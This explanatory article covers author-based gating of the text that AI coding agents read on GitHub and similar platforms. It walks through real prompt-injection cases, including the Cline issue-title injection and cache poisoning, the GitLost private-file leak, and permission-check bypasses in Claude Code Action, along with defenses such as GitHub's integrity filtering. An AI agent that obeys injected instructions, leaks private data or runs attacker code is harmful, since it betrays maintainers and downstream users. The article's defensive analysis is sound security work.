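# Author-reputation gating as a defense for AI agents that read open community content

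## Why would an agent need to know who wrote what it reads?

Author-reputation gating is a security measure for AI agents that read text from strangers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or posting replies, and reading the results. Ordinary software around the model checks who wrote each piece of text and lets the agent see it, or act on it, only if the agent's operator has reason to trust that author.

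Agents encounter strangers' text mostly on shared platforms. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code (a pull request). Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, used to read all of this themselves. Many now have agents label new issues, look for duplicates, review pull requests and in some cases write the fix. Agents also read forum posts, wiki pages and software package descriptions. Open community content means any text on a shared platform that people outside the operator's control can write.

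### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with no separate channel for instructions. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the issue the agent has just fetched all arrive in that sequence. Older software, such as a database, can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name.

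Developers add labels that mark which text came from the developer, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give those labels weight. But the labels are themselves tokens, and respecting them is a learned behavior that can fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) points to experiments in which researchers moved an instruction from one labelled role to another and often saw no change in the output. The output alone does not show whether the model misidentified the role or identified it correctly and ignored the ranking of roles.

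In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The attacker never needs to communicate with the agent directly. The harm depends on what the agent can do. A summarizer may produce a slanted summary, while an agent with a command line and access to passwords may give those passwords to the attacker.

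### How common the attacks are

The broadest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The team processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches. Then they checked the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and threw out tutorials, news articles and code samples that merely quoted such phrases. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one page in 124,000. (Two further sources, which catalogue servers connected to the internet, brought the collection to 15,387. The team searched those sources for known phrases only, so they add examples but say little about prevalence.)

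Few of these injections tried to steal anything. Across the whole collection, only 13 sought to extract data, while many tried to keep AI scrapers away or feed them junk. In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections themselves. Job advertisements and similar listings from third parties made up 17.6%, and comments and other user contributions made up 1.8%, or 220 injections. These totals are a lower bound, because a phrase search misses disguised wording and most other languages, and Common Crawl holds little of the content behind logins, where much community discussion takes place.

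The injections also did not work very often. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages that contained them, in 5,200 runs. Small models followed the injected instruction in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% on plain text and at most 1.1% when the page kept some of its structure. Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and also found mostly crude attempts, though the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

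The open web is a poor guide to GitHub, where a project's own agents read what strangers write. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display to people but that agents receive in full. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

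Such attacks are very rare, but the attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, 24 were addressed to a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, four carried out none of them. The fifth, a small, fast model, carried out 8. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that has to run on every new issue, so this result may matter more than the other four.

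The census excludes anything a human reader can see. It would have missed the best-known case on GitHub, where the injection was visible in the title of an issue.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than 5 million installs, by its makers' count. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer new issues. The software that connected Claude to GitHub had an option to let users without write access to the project start the agent. Cline set that option to a wildcard, so anyone with a GitHub account could do so by opening an issue. The issue's title went directly into the model's instructions, and the agent could run shell commands.

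*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how instructions in a title could lead the agent to install a package of the attacker's choosing, which would run the attacker's code. That code would have had few permissions of its own. But automated jobs on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of reusable files, and Cline's nightly release job loaded files from it. An attacker could replace the legitimate files with doctored ones and wait for the release job to load them. That job had the tokens for publishing Cline to its users.

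Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. Cline later explained in its *Postmortem* (2026) that it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and withdrew support for 2.3.0 at 11:30. Users downloaded the unauthorized version about 4,000 times in those eight hours, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity that The Hacker News reported. The only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, but whoever held the token could have shipped malware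 instead.

The injection flaw probably led to the theft of the token, though nobody has published direct proof. Khan showed that the injection worked on a copy of the project but did not try it on Cline's own repository, as somebody else later did. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from an archive of public GitHub events. The issue was dated January 28, twelve days before Khan went public, and its title carried an injection that closely followed Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public repository. The account that posted it had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation and had copied Cline's repository twelve minutes earlier. Its owner remains unknown. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognized as a sign of cache tampering. On February 10, an anonymous correspondent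 told Khan that they had working publishing credentials.

There is no published record of the token leaving Cline's systems. Khan calls the issue agent only the "most obvious path". Cline describes the chain in terms of what an attacker could do, and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the actor "reportedly" exploited it. The Hacker News went beyond the published evidence when it wrote that this is exactly what happened.

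The case for a gate does not depend on settling this. An account with no standing in the project could put text in front of an agent that had a shell. If Cline had let only people with write access start the agent, the January 28 issue would not have reached it. Instead of this restriction, Khan recommended that Cline remove the agent's shell and file-writing tools, keep caches out of release jobs, and give nightly builds separate credentials. Without the shell, the chain Khan described could not have started, no matter who wrote the issue.

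### Why look at the author instead of the words?

Phrase lists are a poor alternative to checking who wrote a text, because they flag too many harmless passages as attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After routine exclusions, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false alarms. Most of those were ordinary English or people discussing and testing prompt injection, which programmers often do.

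Trained classifiers can catch more, but an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested several detectors against a program that revised its text in response to their output, and the program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them. The program could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

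Models have become harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attack texts had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and human testers are now finding fewer attacks that work too. The same team, at Google DeepMind, then used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks. The agents found some that worked even against the most robust model in the study, and they found more when the attacking model was more capable. This fits the view of Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone. An attacker can rewrite a paragraph a thousand times with little effort, and one success may be enough.

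GitHub records which account posted each issue and comment, and the wording of a post can't change that record. Ordinary code can also look up the account before the model reads anything, so persuasive text can't influence the lookup.

The GitHub census gives this some support. Thirteen of the 43 attacks came from the accounts of repository owners, eleven of them from one person who was baiting other people's agents. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the target project and one from an account that no longer exists. A rule admitting only the project's own people would have kept out at least those 29. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects to filter hidden text by author rather than by format, because stripping all of it would also remove the notes that projects write for their own agents. However, gates would give attackers a reason to look like insiders.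 The attackers in the census had little reason to do so, because an ordinary account was often enough to put text in front of an agent.

### The Rule of Two

On October 31, 2025 Meta set out a design rule that gives author filtering a definite job. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, at least until models can reliably detect and refuse injections:

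- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read potentially hostile text, access something worth stealing or damaging, and take actions should not run without supervision, such as a person approving what it does. A serious attack depends on all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

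It can be hard to tell how many of these properties an agent has. Cline's agent clearly had A and C. But its GitHub permissions were narrow, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for using Claude. The publishing tokens were two steps away, behind the shared cache. A developer checking the design in December 2025 might have missed how much of B the agent had.

Author filtering can remove A while keeping the other two. Meta gives the hypothetical example of an internal coding agent that writes and runs code across a company's own infrastructure. The agent needs to access and change production systems, and asking a person to approve each step would defeat its purpose. Meta proposes using "author-lineage" to filter every data source that enters the agent's context, with human reviewers who can release items blocked by mistake. The company does not explain how to compute author-lineage.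 The term seems to mean tracing everyone who contributed to a piece of data, not just the last account to touch it, which would be much harder than reading the name on a comment. A simpler example in the same document is an email assistant that processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.

This arrangement relies heavily on the filter. The coding agent keeps its access and its power to act, so a single hostile paragraph under a trusted name restores all three properties. Meta presents the rule as a way to supplement, not replace, giving agents only the privileges they need.

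### Kinds of gate, and how to get past them

An author gate is a rule that admits or excludes text based on who wrote it, and a project can apply one at two points. A trigger gate controls who may start an agent run. Cline's wildcard switched this gate off. A context gate, such as GitHub's integrity filtering, controls whose text the agent may read during a run. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix an issue on which a stranger has commented. The maintainer passes the trigger gate, and the agent reads the stranger's comment with the rest of the thread unless a context gate removes it.

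Either gate needs a basis for trusting an author. Role-based trust comes from a permission that someone granted, such as write access to a repository. A system computes earned reputation from past behavior, such as merged changes, votes or the age of an account. Requiring a role is stricter, but it shuts out most people who file bug reports. Reputation can let some of them back in, provided that attackers cannot easily meet the same standard. Account age looks like a weak standard on present evidence. Among the 35 GitHub attacks whose authors' accounts still exist, Nakibly and Babo found a median account age of 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old.

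An attacker who cannot get past an author gate with persuasive text can still try to write under a name the gate accepts. In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of an account that others already trust. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities to gain influence meant for many people. In reputation farming, the attacker behaves well long enough to become trusted and then abuses that trust, as happened with the xz backdoor.

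## How does a gate decide what reaches the agent?

GitHub has published the rules of one author gate in enough detail to trace how it handles a single comment. The gate is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on a project's repository. A maintainer describes a task, such as labeling new issues, in ordinary language, and the software turns the description into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to October 28, 2026, after previews in February and June.

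GitHub calls the gate integrity filtering. It is a context gate, although GitHub does not always describe it as one. GitHub's reference page describes a filter on reading, but its *Weekly Update* (2026) presents the levels as control over what content can "trigger your workflows".

### From tool call to filtered result

The agent reads GitHub by calling tools, and each call passes through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub. The reference page and an article from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, explain what happens there. Suppose the agent asks for a list of open issues:

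1. The gateway intercepts the response before the model receives it.
2. A component called a guard gives each issue an integrity level, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has vetted it.
3. A second component, the reference monitor, compares that level with the minimum set for the workflow.
4. The gateway removes every issue below the minimum and passes on the rest.
5. It logs each removal, with the author's username, the author's relationship to the project, the tool call and the reason.

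The model takes no part in the filtering and gets only the shorter list, so an agent could report that nobody has complained about a bug when several strangers have. The maintainer can use the log to find runs in which the gateway removed something. GitHub Next suggests starting with a fairly strict minimum, reading the log, and adjusting the minimum if the agent is missing things it needs.

Only the guard contains logic specific to GitHub. The reference monitor compares labels without interpreting them, so GitHub can add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor.

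Agents and scripts can also read GitHub through its command-line program, and a filter that covered only the tools would be easy to walk around. GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, the gateway's documentation as of July 2026, describes a proxy that recognizes about 50 patterns of web request and 15 patterns of structured query and runs the same checks on them. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.)

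A version of this proxy also filters the setup steps that run before the agent starts, but there it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. It ignores labels and the lists of blocked and trusted users. If a setup step saves open issues to a file for the agent to read, the file could include an issue that a maintainer had marked as off limits.

A gateway also can't filter content that doesn't pass through it. For example, Cline's agent received the issue title in its instructions, so a filter on tool results would not have caught it.

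### The levels and the people behind them

The highest level, "merged", covers merged pull requests and any commit (a recorded change to the code) that has reached the project's main branch, regardless of author. A stranger's code that a maintainer has merged outranks a comment by the project's owner, because merging is an act of review.

The next level, "approved", covers whatever the project's own people write, everything in a private repository, and posts by recognized bots such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies. It also covers pull requests on a public repository that come from a branch of that repository rather than from someone's separate copy. Only people with write access can create such a branch, so this rule is stricter than it may seem.

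"Unapproved" and "none" are for outsiders, and "blocked" is for accounts the maintainer has listed by name. A maintainer can choose any of the top four levels as the minimum. The gate excludes blocked accounts even when the minimum is "none".

The guard sorts people into these levels by their author association, a value that GitHub attaches to issues, comments and pull requests. The *About enums* page of GitHub's developer documentation defines each value in one line.

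| Author association | GitHub's definition, paraphrased | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OWNER | Owns the repository | approved |
| MEMBER | Belongs to the organization that owns the repository | approved |
| COLLABORATOR | Has an invitation to collaborate on the repository | approved |
| CONTRIBUTOR | Has committed to the repository before | unapproved |
| FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR | Has not committed to the repository before | unapproved |
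| FIRST_TIMER | Has not committed to anything on GitHub before | none |
| NONE | Has no association with the repository | none |

(There is one more value, MANNEQUIN, a placeholder for a user whom nobody has claimed. GitHub's table of levels leaves it out.)

As documented, "unapproved" admits people who have never committed to the project. The reference page's table puts FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR, the label for such people, at that level alongside CONTRIBUTOR. The page's advice on choosing a level contradicts the table by recommending "unapproved" for keeping out "anonymous or first-time interactions". A maintainer who followed the advice without checking the table would expect a stricter gate than the one they got.

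In practice the gate may be stricter. A person who has never committed to the repository fits FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR but could also fit NONE. The code editor Zed has a script that tags newcomers' pull requests. A comment in *First-contribution autolabeler* describes a suspected GitHub bug that gives first-time contributors the value NONE, so the script treats everyone without a known association as new. If GitHub's gate receives the same value, those newcomers drop to "none" and a minimum of "unapproved" removes their posts. A project that cares which newcomers get through should check the log rather than rely on the name of the level.

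### Defaults

If the maintainer of a public repository sets no minimum, the software applies "approved". Private and internal repositories get no filter by default. Everything in a private repository counts as "approved" unless someone has refused it or blocked its author, so an "approved" minimum there would exclude only that refused or blocked content.

GitHub tightened the public default soon after introducing it. Until version 0.62.5, released on March 21, 2026, workflows that logged in through a GitHub App (which gives software its own identity on the site) were exempt from the minimum, even on public repositories. In September, version 0.88.4 began generating data-flow policies for these workflows automatically, according to GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026).

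"Approved" is a poor fit for an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports, as the Agentic Workflows developers found on their own project. Their *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counts 174 removals on March 31 and 265 on April 1. One triage agent accounted for 54% of them and another for 18%, because the gateway kept removing the community issues they tried to read. The same issues came up run after run, so the counts overstate how many separate posts the agents missed.

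GitHub advises setting the minimum according to what the agent can do. Its guide to maintaining a repository with agents, *Example*, recommends "approved" or "merged" for agents that change code, "unapproved" for triage, and "none" for spotting spam, provided the agent makes no direct changes. As in Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that reads riskier text should have less power to act on it. Agentic Workflows supports this with a list of declared outputs. If a workflow declares only labels and comments, the software rejects an attempt to open a pull request, whatever the agent has read.

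The guide sets its triage agent to the "unapproved" level, which removes posts by anyone whose association is NONE. On a popular project, that probably includes many people who report bugs. The agent therefore doesn't see all incoming content, although the guide says it sees everything, including posts from untrusted users.

The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs carry out its writes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these limits on output do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. A project that has added either one relies more heavily on the filter.

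By default, GitHub's tools let the agent read the current repository and every public one. But an author association applies to only one repository. Someone with no standing in a project still owns any repository they create, so on a literal reading of the levels, their posts there qualify as "approved". A maintainer can prevent this by limiting the agent to the current repository with one line of configuration.

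### Exceptions for single items

A minimum role requirement will sometimes block a useful bug report or let in content that an agent should ignore. GitHub gives maintainers several ways to make exceptions.

Two of them apply to people. A maintainer can list trusted users, whose posts rise to "approved" whatever the author's association, and blocked users, whose posts never get through. GitHub suggests the trusted list for contractors and partner developers. An organization can keep both lists centrally, so a security team can block an account everywhere without editing each workflow.

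The others apply to single items and include endorsement. If a maintainer has named "human-reviewed" as an approval label, adding that label to a stranger's issue raises the issue to "approved". A refusal label such as "needs-security-review" lowers an item to "none", even if an owner wrote it.

Reactions serve a similar purpose to labels and take less effort. If the project has enabled this feature, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". Reactions also work on individual comments, whereas labels apply only to whole issues and pull requests. But people use hearts for other reasons too, so a maintainer who hearts a newcomer's comment to be friendly also clears it for the agent to read.

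The published rule for approval labels checks whether the label is present, not who added it. If a triage agent can apply labels, a stranger might write an issue that persuades it to add the approval label, and a second, more powerful agent could then read the issue. Maintainers should not let agents apply approval labels.

GitHub's two accounts of how these exceptions combine don't quite match. The pseudocode below takes its order from the reference page and its handling of reactions from the GitHub Next article:

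```
effective_level(item):
    if author is in blocked_users:         return blocked
    if item has a refusal label:           return none

    level = base level from association, merge status, visibility
    if author is in trusted_users:         level = max(level, approved)
    if item has an approval label:         level = max(level, approved)
    if a qualified person endorsed it:     level = max(level, approved)
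    if a qualified person disapproved:     level = min(level, none)
    return level

show the item only if effective_level(item) >= minimum
```

An endorsement never lowers an item's level, because the gate takes the maximum. A merged pull request with an approval label therefore stays at "merged". A "qualified" person is someone at "approved" or above, unless the maintainer changes that setting.

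The article lists six steps and doesn't mention refusal labels. The reference page includes refusal labels but describes reactions only outside its ordered list. Neither specifies what happens when an item has both a refusal label and a heart reaction. The pseudocode gives the refusal label priority, which is safer and fits GitHub's statement that refusal always overrides promotion.

They also differ on what a thumbs-down does. In the article, it caps an item's level. On the reference page, it sets the level to a value the maintainer can configure, which is "unapproved" in one of the page's examples. Both rules give the same result for an owner's comment, but not for a stranger's, which starts at "none". A cap would leave the stranger's comment at "none", while setting it to "unapproved" would raise its level and make it visible to more agents. GitHub presumably doesn't intend this, and a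 maintainer can avoid the problem by keeping the default value of "none".

### One issue under four minimums

Suppose the owner of a public project opens an issue about a crash, then comments to ask for a log file. A past contributor replies with a guess at the cause. A stranger, whose association is NONE, posts the exact steps that make the program crash. Nobody has added labels or reactions. An agent now requests the comments.

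| Minimum | Owner's comment | Past contributor's comment | Stranger's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| merged | removed | removed | removed |
| approved | shown | removed | removed |
| unapproved | shown | shown | removed |
| none | shown | shown | shown |

The setting in the top row hides even the owner's comments. A comment can't be merged, so an agent at this minimum sees accepted code but no discussion. GitHub Next recommends the setting for agents that review or restructure code.

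At "approved", the default, the agent sees a request for a log file but neither of the replies. The stranger's comment is the most useful for fixing the bug, but it gets through only at "none". If GitHub had classed the stranger as a FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR, the same comment, with the same risk, would also get through at "unapproved".

If the owner finds the stranger's steps sensible and gives the comment a thumbs-up, it rises to "approved", and an agent on the default setting can read it. The past contributor's guess stays hidden until someone endorses it too, so how much of a thread the agent sees depends on how much the maintainers have had time to read. If another maintainer later notices something odd in the stranger's comment and gives it a thumbs-down, it falls back to "none", because a thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up.

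### The rules of information flow beneath the levels

The levels are a simplified interface to decentralized information flow control (the "DIFC" in GitHub's logs), an older idea from computer security. Every piece of data and every agent carries two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label S records where information came from, such as a particular private repository. The integrity label I records how much to trust it.

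GitHub Next gives two rules. An agent may read a resource only if

S(resource) ⊆ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊇ I(agent's minimum).

It may write to a resource only if

S(resource) ⊇ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

The first half of the read rule requires the agent to already have clearance for every secret in the resource. The second half is the author gate. Each integrity level includes the tags of the levels below it, so the past contributor's comment carries {none, unapproved}, while an agent with the default minimum requires {none, unapproved, approved}. The gateway removes the comment because it lacks the "approved" tag. The nesting appears in the April report, where all of the logged removals involved the tag for "none" and 22% also involved the tag for "unapproved".

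The write rule works in the opposite direction from the read rule. An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so the agent can't post there and leak the private material. The rule's integrity check stops text from gaining trust as it passes through an agent. Without this check, an agent could repeat a stranger's comment under a trusted bot's name, and the next agent would receive it as "approved".

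GitHub has put these rules into effect gradually. Integrity filtering applies the integrity half of the read rule. When GitHub Next wrote its article, the system tracked secrecy tags but did not yet act on them, and GitHub Next warned that filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories. By July 2026, according to the gateway's documentation, servers that send output needed a policy listing the secrecy tags they accept, and a workflow in a public repository could read only public repositories unless its maintainer changed the setting.

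### Lockdown mode and Copilot

Integrity filtering replaced lockdown mode, a coarser setting on GitHub's MCP server, the program that gives agents their GitHub tools. Lockdown mode checks only whether an author can push code to the repository. As GitHub described it at launch, an agent that requests an issue or pull request gets an error if the author lacks push access. If the agent requests comments or reviews, it gets a list without entries from users who lack that access. Private repositories are unaffected.

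In the crash example, lockdown mode would show the owner's comment and hide the other two, just as a minimum of "approved" does. The results can differ for someone who belongs to the organization that owns a repository but can't push to it. A minimum of "approved" admits that person because it accepts MEMBER, while lockdown mode does not because it requires push access. The difference could be large in a company with thousands of employees on GitHub.

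Lockdown mode's larger problem was that it had no middle setting. An older GitHub guide to Agentic Workflows recommended it as protection against injected instructions, floods of spam that fill up an agent's context, and people who impersonate maintainers. The same guide said to switch it off for triage, planning, spam detection and public dashboards, which are many of the jobs a public project would want an agent to do. On March 19, 2026, version 0.62.2 of Agentic Workflows replaced lockdown mode with the levels.

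GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the Copilot coding agent, can take on an issue, write the code and open a pull request. It combines a trigger gate with a context gate. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it responds only to people with write access to the repository.

Sources differ slightly on what happens to comments from users without write access. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the agent ignores them. That could mean only that these comments don't set the agent to work, while the model can still read them later. A copy of GitHub's documentation, *risks and mitigations*, says more definitely that they "are never presented to the agent". If so, a hidden instruction in such a comment can't influence a run that a maintainer starts. That statement covers comments, but a maintainer can also give the agent an issue that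 a stranger wrote.

GitHub later narrowed the trigger further. According to its product update *Copilot coding agent*, Copilot now changes its pull request only when someone with write access mentions it by name. Maintainers had wanted to leave notes for one another without the agent treating them as instructions. Outsiders can still comment on Copilot's work, and a maintainer who likes a suggestion can repeat it in a comment addressed to the agent. This is also endorsement in a way, but only the maintainer's own words reach the agent.

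Agentic Workflows can also use the author's association to decide whether to start a run. GitHub's example excludes trusted authors rather than untrusted ones. Its moderation agent skips comments by owners, members and collaborators because they don't need moderation.

Both Copilot and the MCP server also strip hidden text before it reaches the model. The MCP server does this by default for issues and pull requests, removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and concealed parts of code blocks. Nakibly and Babo's objection about projects' own hidden notes applies here, but stripping removes hidden instructions posted from a trusted account, which an author gate would let through.

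### Allowlists and scores

Outside a code repository, users may not have roles that a gate can check. An agent that answers email or chat messages can instead use a sender allowlist, a list of the people whose messages it will process. Meta's hypothetical email assistant works this way. GitHub's list of trusted users is also an allowlist, added on top of a system of roles.

An allowlist is easy to understand and audit. It suits a personal assistant with a few dozen regular correspondents, but it would work badly for a public project, where the next useful bug report may come from someone no maintainer has heard of. A person also has to decide on each new name, and allowlists tend to grow because people remember to add a contractor more reliably than to remove one.

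Software could make that decision instead of a person by computing a score from each author's earned reputation and comparing it with a threshold, just as GitHub's gateway compares levels. The rest of the process would stay the same. GitHub's CONTRIBUTOR level is already a crude measure of this kind, since it depends on past behavior, but a single commit is enough to earn it. Someone who corrected a spelling mistake five years ago has the same level as someone who has written half the code but was never invited to collaborate. A finer score could distinguish between them, but it would also give attackers a target to work toward.

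## Does the gate check the person whose words the agent reads?

An author gate checks an account before letting text through to the model. If the account belongs to one person and the words came from another, the gate can apply its rule correctly and still admit a stranger's instructions. This can happen without anyone stealing an account or betraying the project. In 2026, researchers found mismatches of this kind in software from Anthropic and GitHub. Most came from a shortcut that must have seemed reasonable, such as checking whoever started the run or reusing an earlier lookup.

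### The person who starts the run

GitHub records the account whose action started an automated run as the run's actor. The actor need not have written anything the agent reads. If a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to a colleague, the maintainer becomes the actor for any run that the assignment starts. A trigger gate that checks the actor allows the run because the actor is a maintainer, and the agent then reads the stranger's issue.

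In *GitLost* (July 6, 2026), Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, described how a run of this kind could leak private files. Levi tested a GitHub Agentic Workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and posted a reply. The agent could also read other repositories, including a private one. The test issue looked like a follow-up to a sales meeting, with a few routine requests, one of which asked for the contents of a file in the private repository. The agent fetched the file, a two-line README, and posted it as a public comment. It could have published anything else it was able to read.

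GitHub had other safeguards, but Levi got past them by varying the wording until the agent complied. The agent's job was to answer requests in issues, which made a hostile request hard to tell from a normal one. A Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* pointed out that user input to an agent like this is supposed to be an instruction. Someone therefore has to decide whose requests the agent should follow.

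Levi writes that an attacker needed no access or credentials and had only to open an issue "and wait". The wait was necessary because the workflow started only when someone assigned the issue, which GitHub normally allows only people with a role in the project to do. Levi says that a GitHub automation made the assignment. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, a separate article with the same title as Levi's, the researchers assigned the issue themselves. A maintainer who assigns an issue has probably at least glanced at it. If an automation assigns every new issue, a gate that checks the assigner will let through issues from anyone, without a person having looked at them.

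It is not clear whether GitHub's integrity filter applied to the test issue. On a public repository the default minimum level is "approved", so the gateway should have removed an issue from a true outsider. Levi's post doesn't mention the filter. The compiled workflow in the researchers' public repository, which mcp.directory quotes, includes an integrity check. But GitHub's software fills in the minimum level and the permitted repositories when the workflow runs, so the file doesn't show those values.

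The two articles also don't give the standing of the account that posted the issue. If the researchers posted it from the account that owned the repository, it counted as "approved" and the filter correctly admitted it. The issue's text might also have bypassed the filter by going directly into the agent's instructions, as at Cline. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened. mcp.directory lists content-integrity filtering among the live defenses that failed, but the filter could have been configured without ranking this issue below the minimum. GitLost therefore shows little about how well integrity filtering works.

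Several developers, some of them commenting on the test issue, objected that Noma had created the problem itself. The workflow's declared permissions allowed it only to read its own repository. The critics pointed out that, for the agent to reach the private repository, the researchers had to create a personal access token (a credential that software uses in place of a password) with access to it and give the agent that token. GitHub's documentation tells users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. News outlets were also divided, with SecurityWeek blaming the product in its headline, *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, and Expert Insights blaming the setup in *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

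The critics are right that a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent would have had nothing private to post. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that the important question is how many organizations have given an agent a similarly broad token. That seems fair too, but nobody has published a count. A narrower token would have left the stranger less to gain, but it would not have changed who was directing the agent. The stranger's requests would still have reached it through somebody else's assignment.

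When the story broke, GitHub had made no code change in response, according to mcp.directory and The Next Web's *GitLost*. Noma and GitHub had discussed updating the documentation. The gateway's documentation from the same month describes a default that keeps workflows in public repositories from reading private ones. That would limit a leak like this one, but it would not fix the mismatch between actor and author. To fix that, the gate has to check who wrote the issue as well as who started the run.

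A project could instead treat assignment as endorsement, but people assign issues for many reasons, such as asking a colleague to investigate or close them. A label used only to clear text for agents records the maintainer's intent much better.

### Accounts that pass because of their type

Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in GitHub's automation. By default, only people with write access to a repository can start it. Until January 2026, however, the permission check exempted GitHub Apps, the accounts that programs use. It let through any account whose name had the ending that GitHub gives to apps, without looking up the account's permissions.

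The exception presumably rested on the assumption that an app can act on a repository only if an administrator has installed it there. RyotaK (2026) showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this isn't true of public repositories. Anyone can register an app, and the app can open an issue on a public repository where nobody has installed it. A stranger who would have failed the check under their own name could therefore pass it by posting through an app, and the agent would then read their text.

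The possible damage was large because Claude's GitHub app can, by default, change a project's code and automation. Anthropic used a workflow with this flaw in Claude Code Action's source repository. An attacker who took over that repository could have altered the software for every project that depended on it.

The software has two modes, and only one had the flaw. The other also checked that the actor was a human user. According to a comment in the code, this check was meant to stop bots from triggering one another in endless loops, so the protection against strangers may have been a side effect. RyotaK reported the problem on January 12, 2026, and by January 16 Anthropic had added the human check to the mode that lacked it. Apps can no longer start the agent unless a project allows them to.

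GitHub's integrity filter handles software accounts more carefully, because it trusts only bots listed by name. The built-in list includes GitHub's own bots, and a project can add others, with GitHub Next giving the example of Renovate, another program that updates dependencies. The project has to maintain its additions, but a stranger can't join the list by registering an app.

Commits need extra care because Git, the software that records changes to code, lets users set the author's name and email address to whatever they like (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). GitHub uses those details to link the commit to a user's profile, so a commit can display a maintainer's name and link to the maintainer's profile even though somebody else wrote it. GitHub attributes issues and comments, by contrast, to the account that was logged in.

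A home-made gate that reads a commit's author field would rely on a name the writer typed in. GitHub's integrity filter mostly avoids the problem by ranking commits on the main branch as "merged" regardless of author. Outside the main branch, a gate could check the account that uploaded the commit or require a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a name.

### Text that changes after the check

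GitHub's record of who posted an issue is reliable, but it doesn't show who wrote the current text. Someone with the right permission can edit another person's issue, and the original author's name stays at the top. If a gate checks that name and the agent fetches the text later, the text may have changed in between.

RyotaK found that this could happen with Claude Code Action. When a trusted user mentioned Claude in an issue, the software checked that user's permissions, started up, and then fetched the issue. Between the check and the fetch, anyone with a token that allowed writing to issues could replace the text. The agent would then read the attacker's words as if they came from someone who had passed the check, in a run with access to much stronger credentials.

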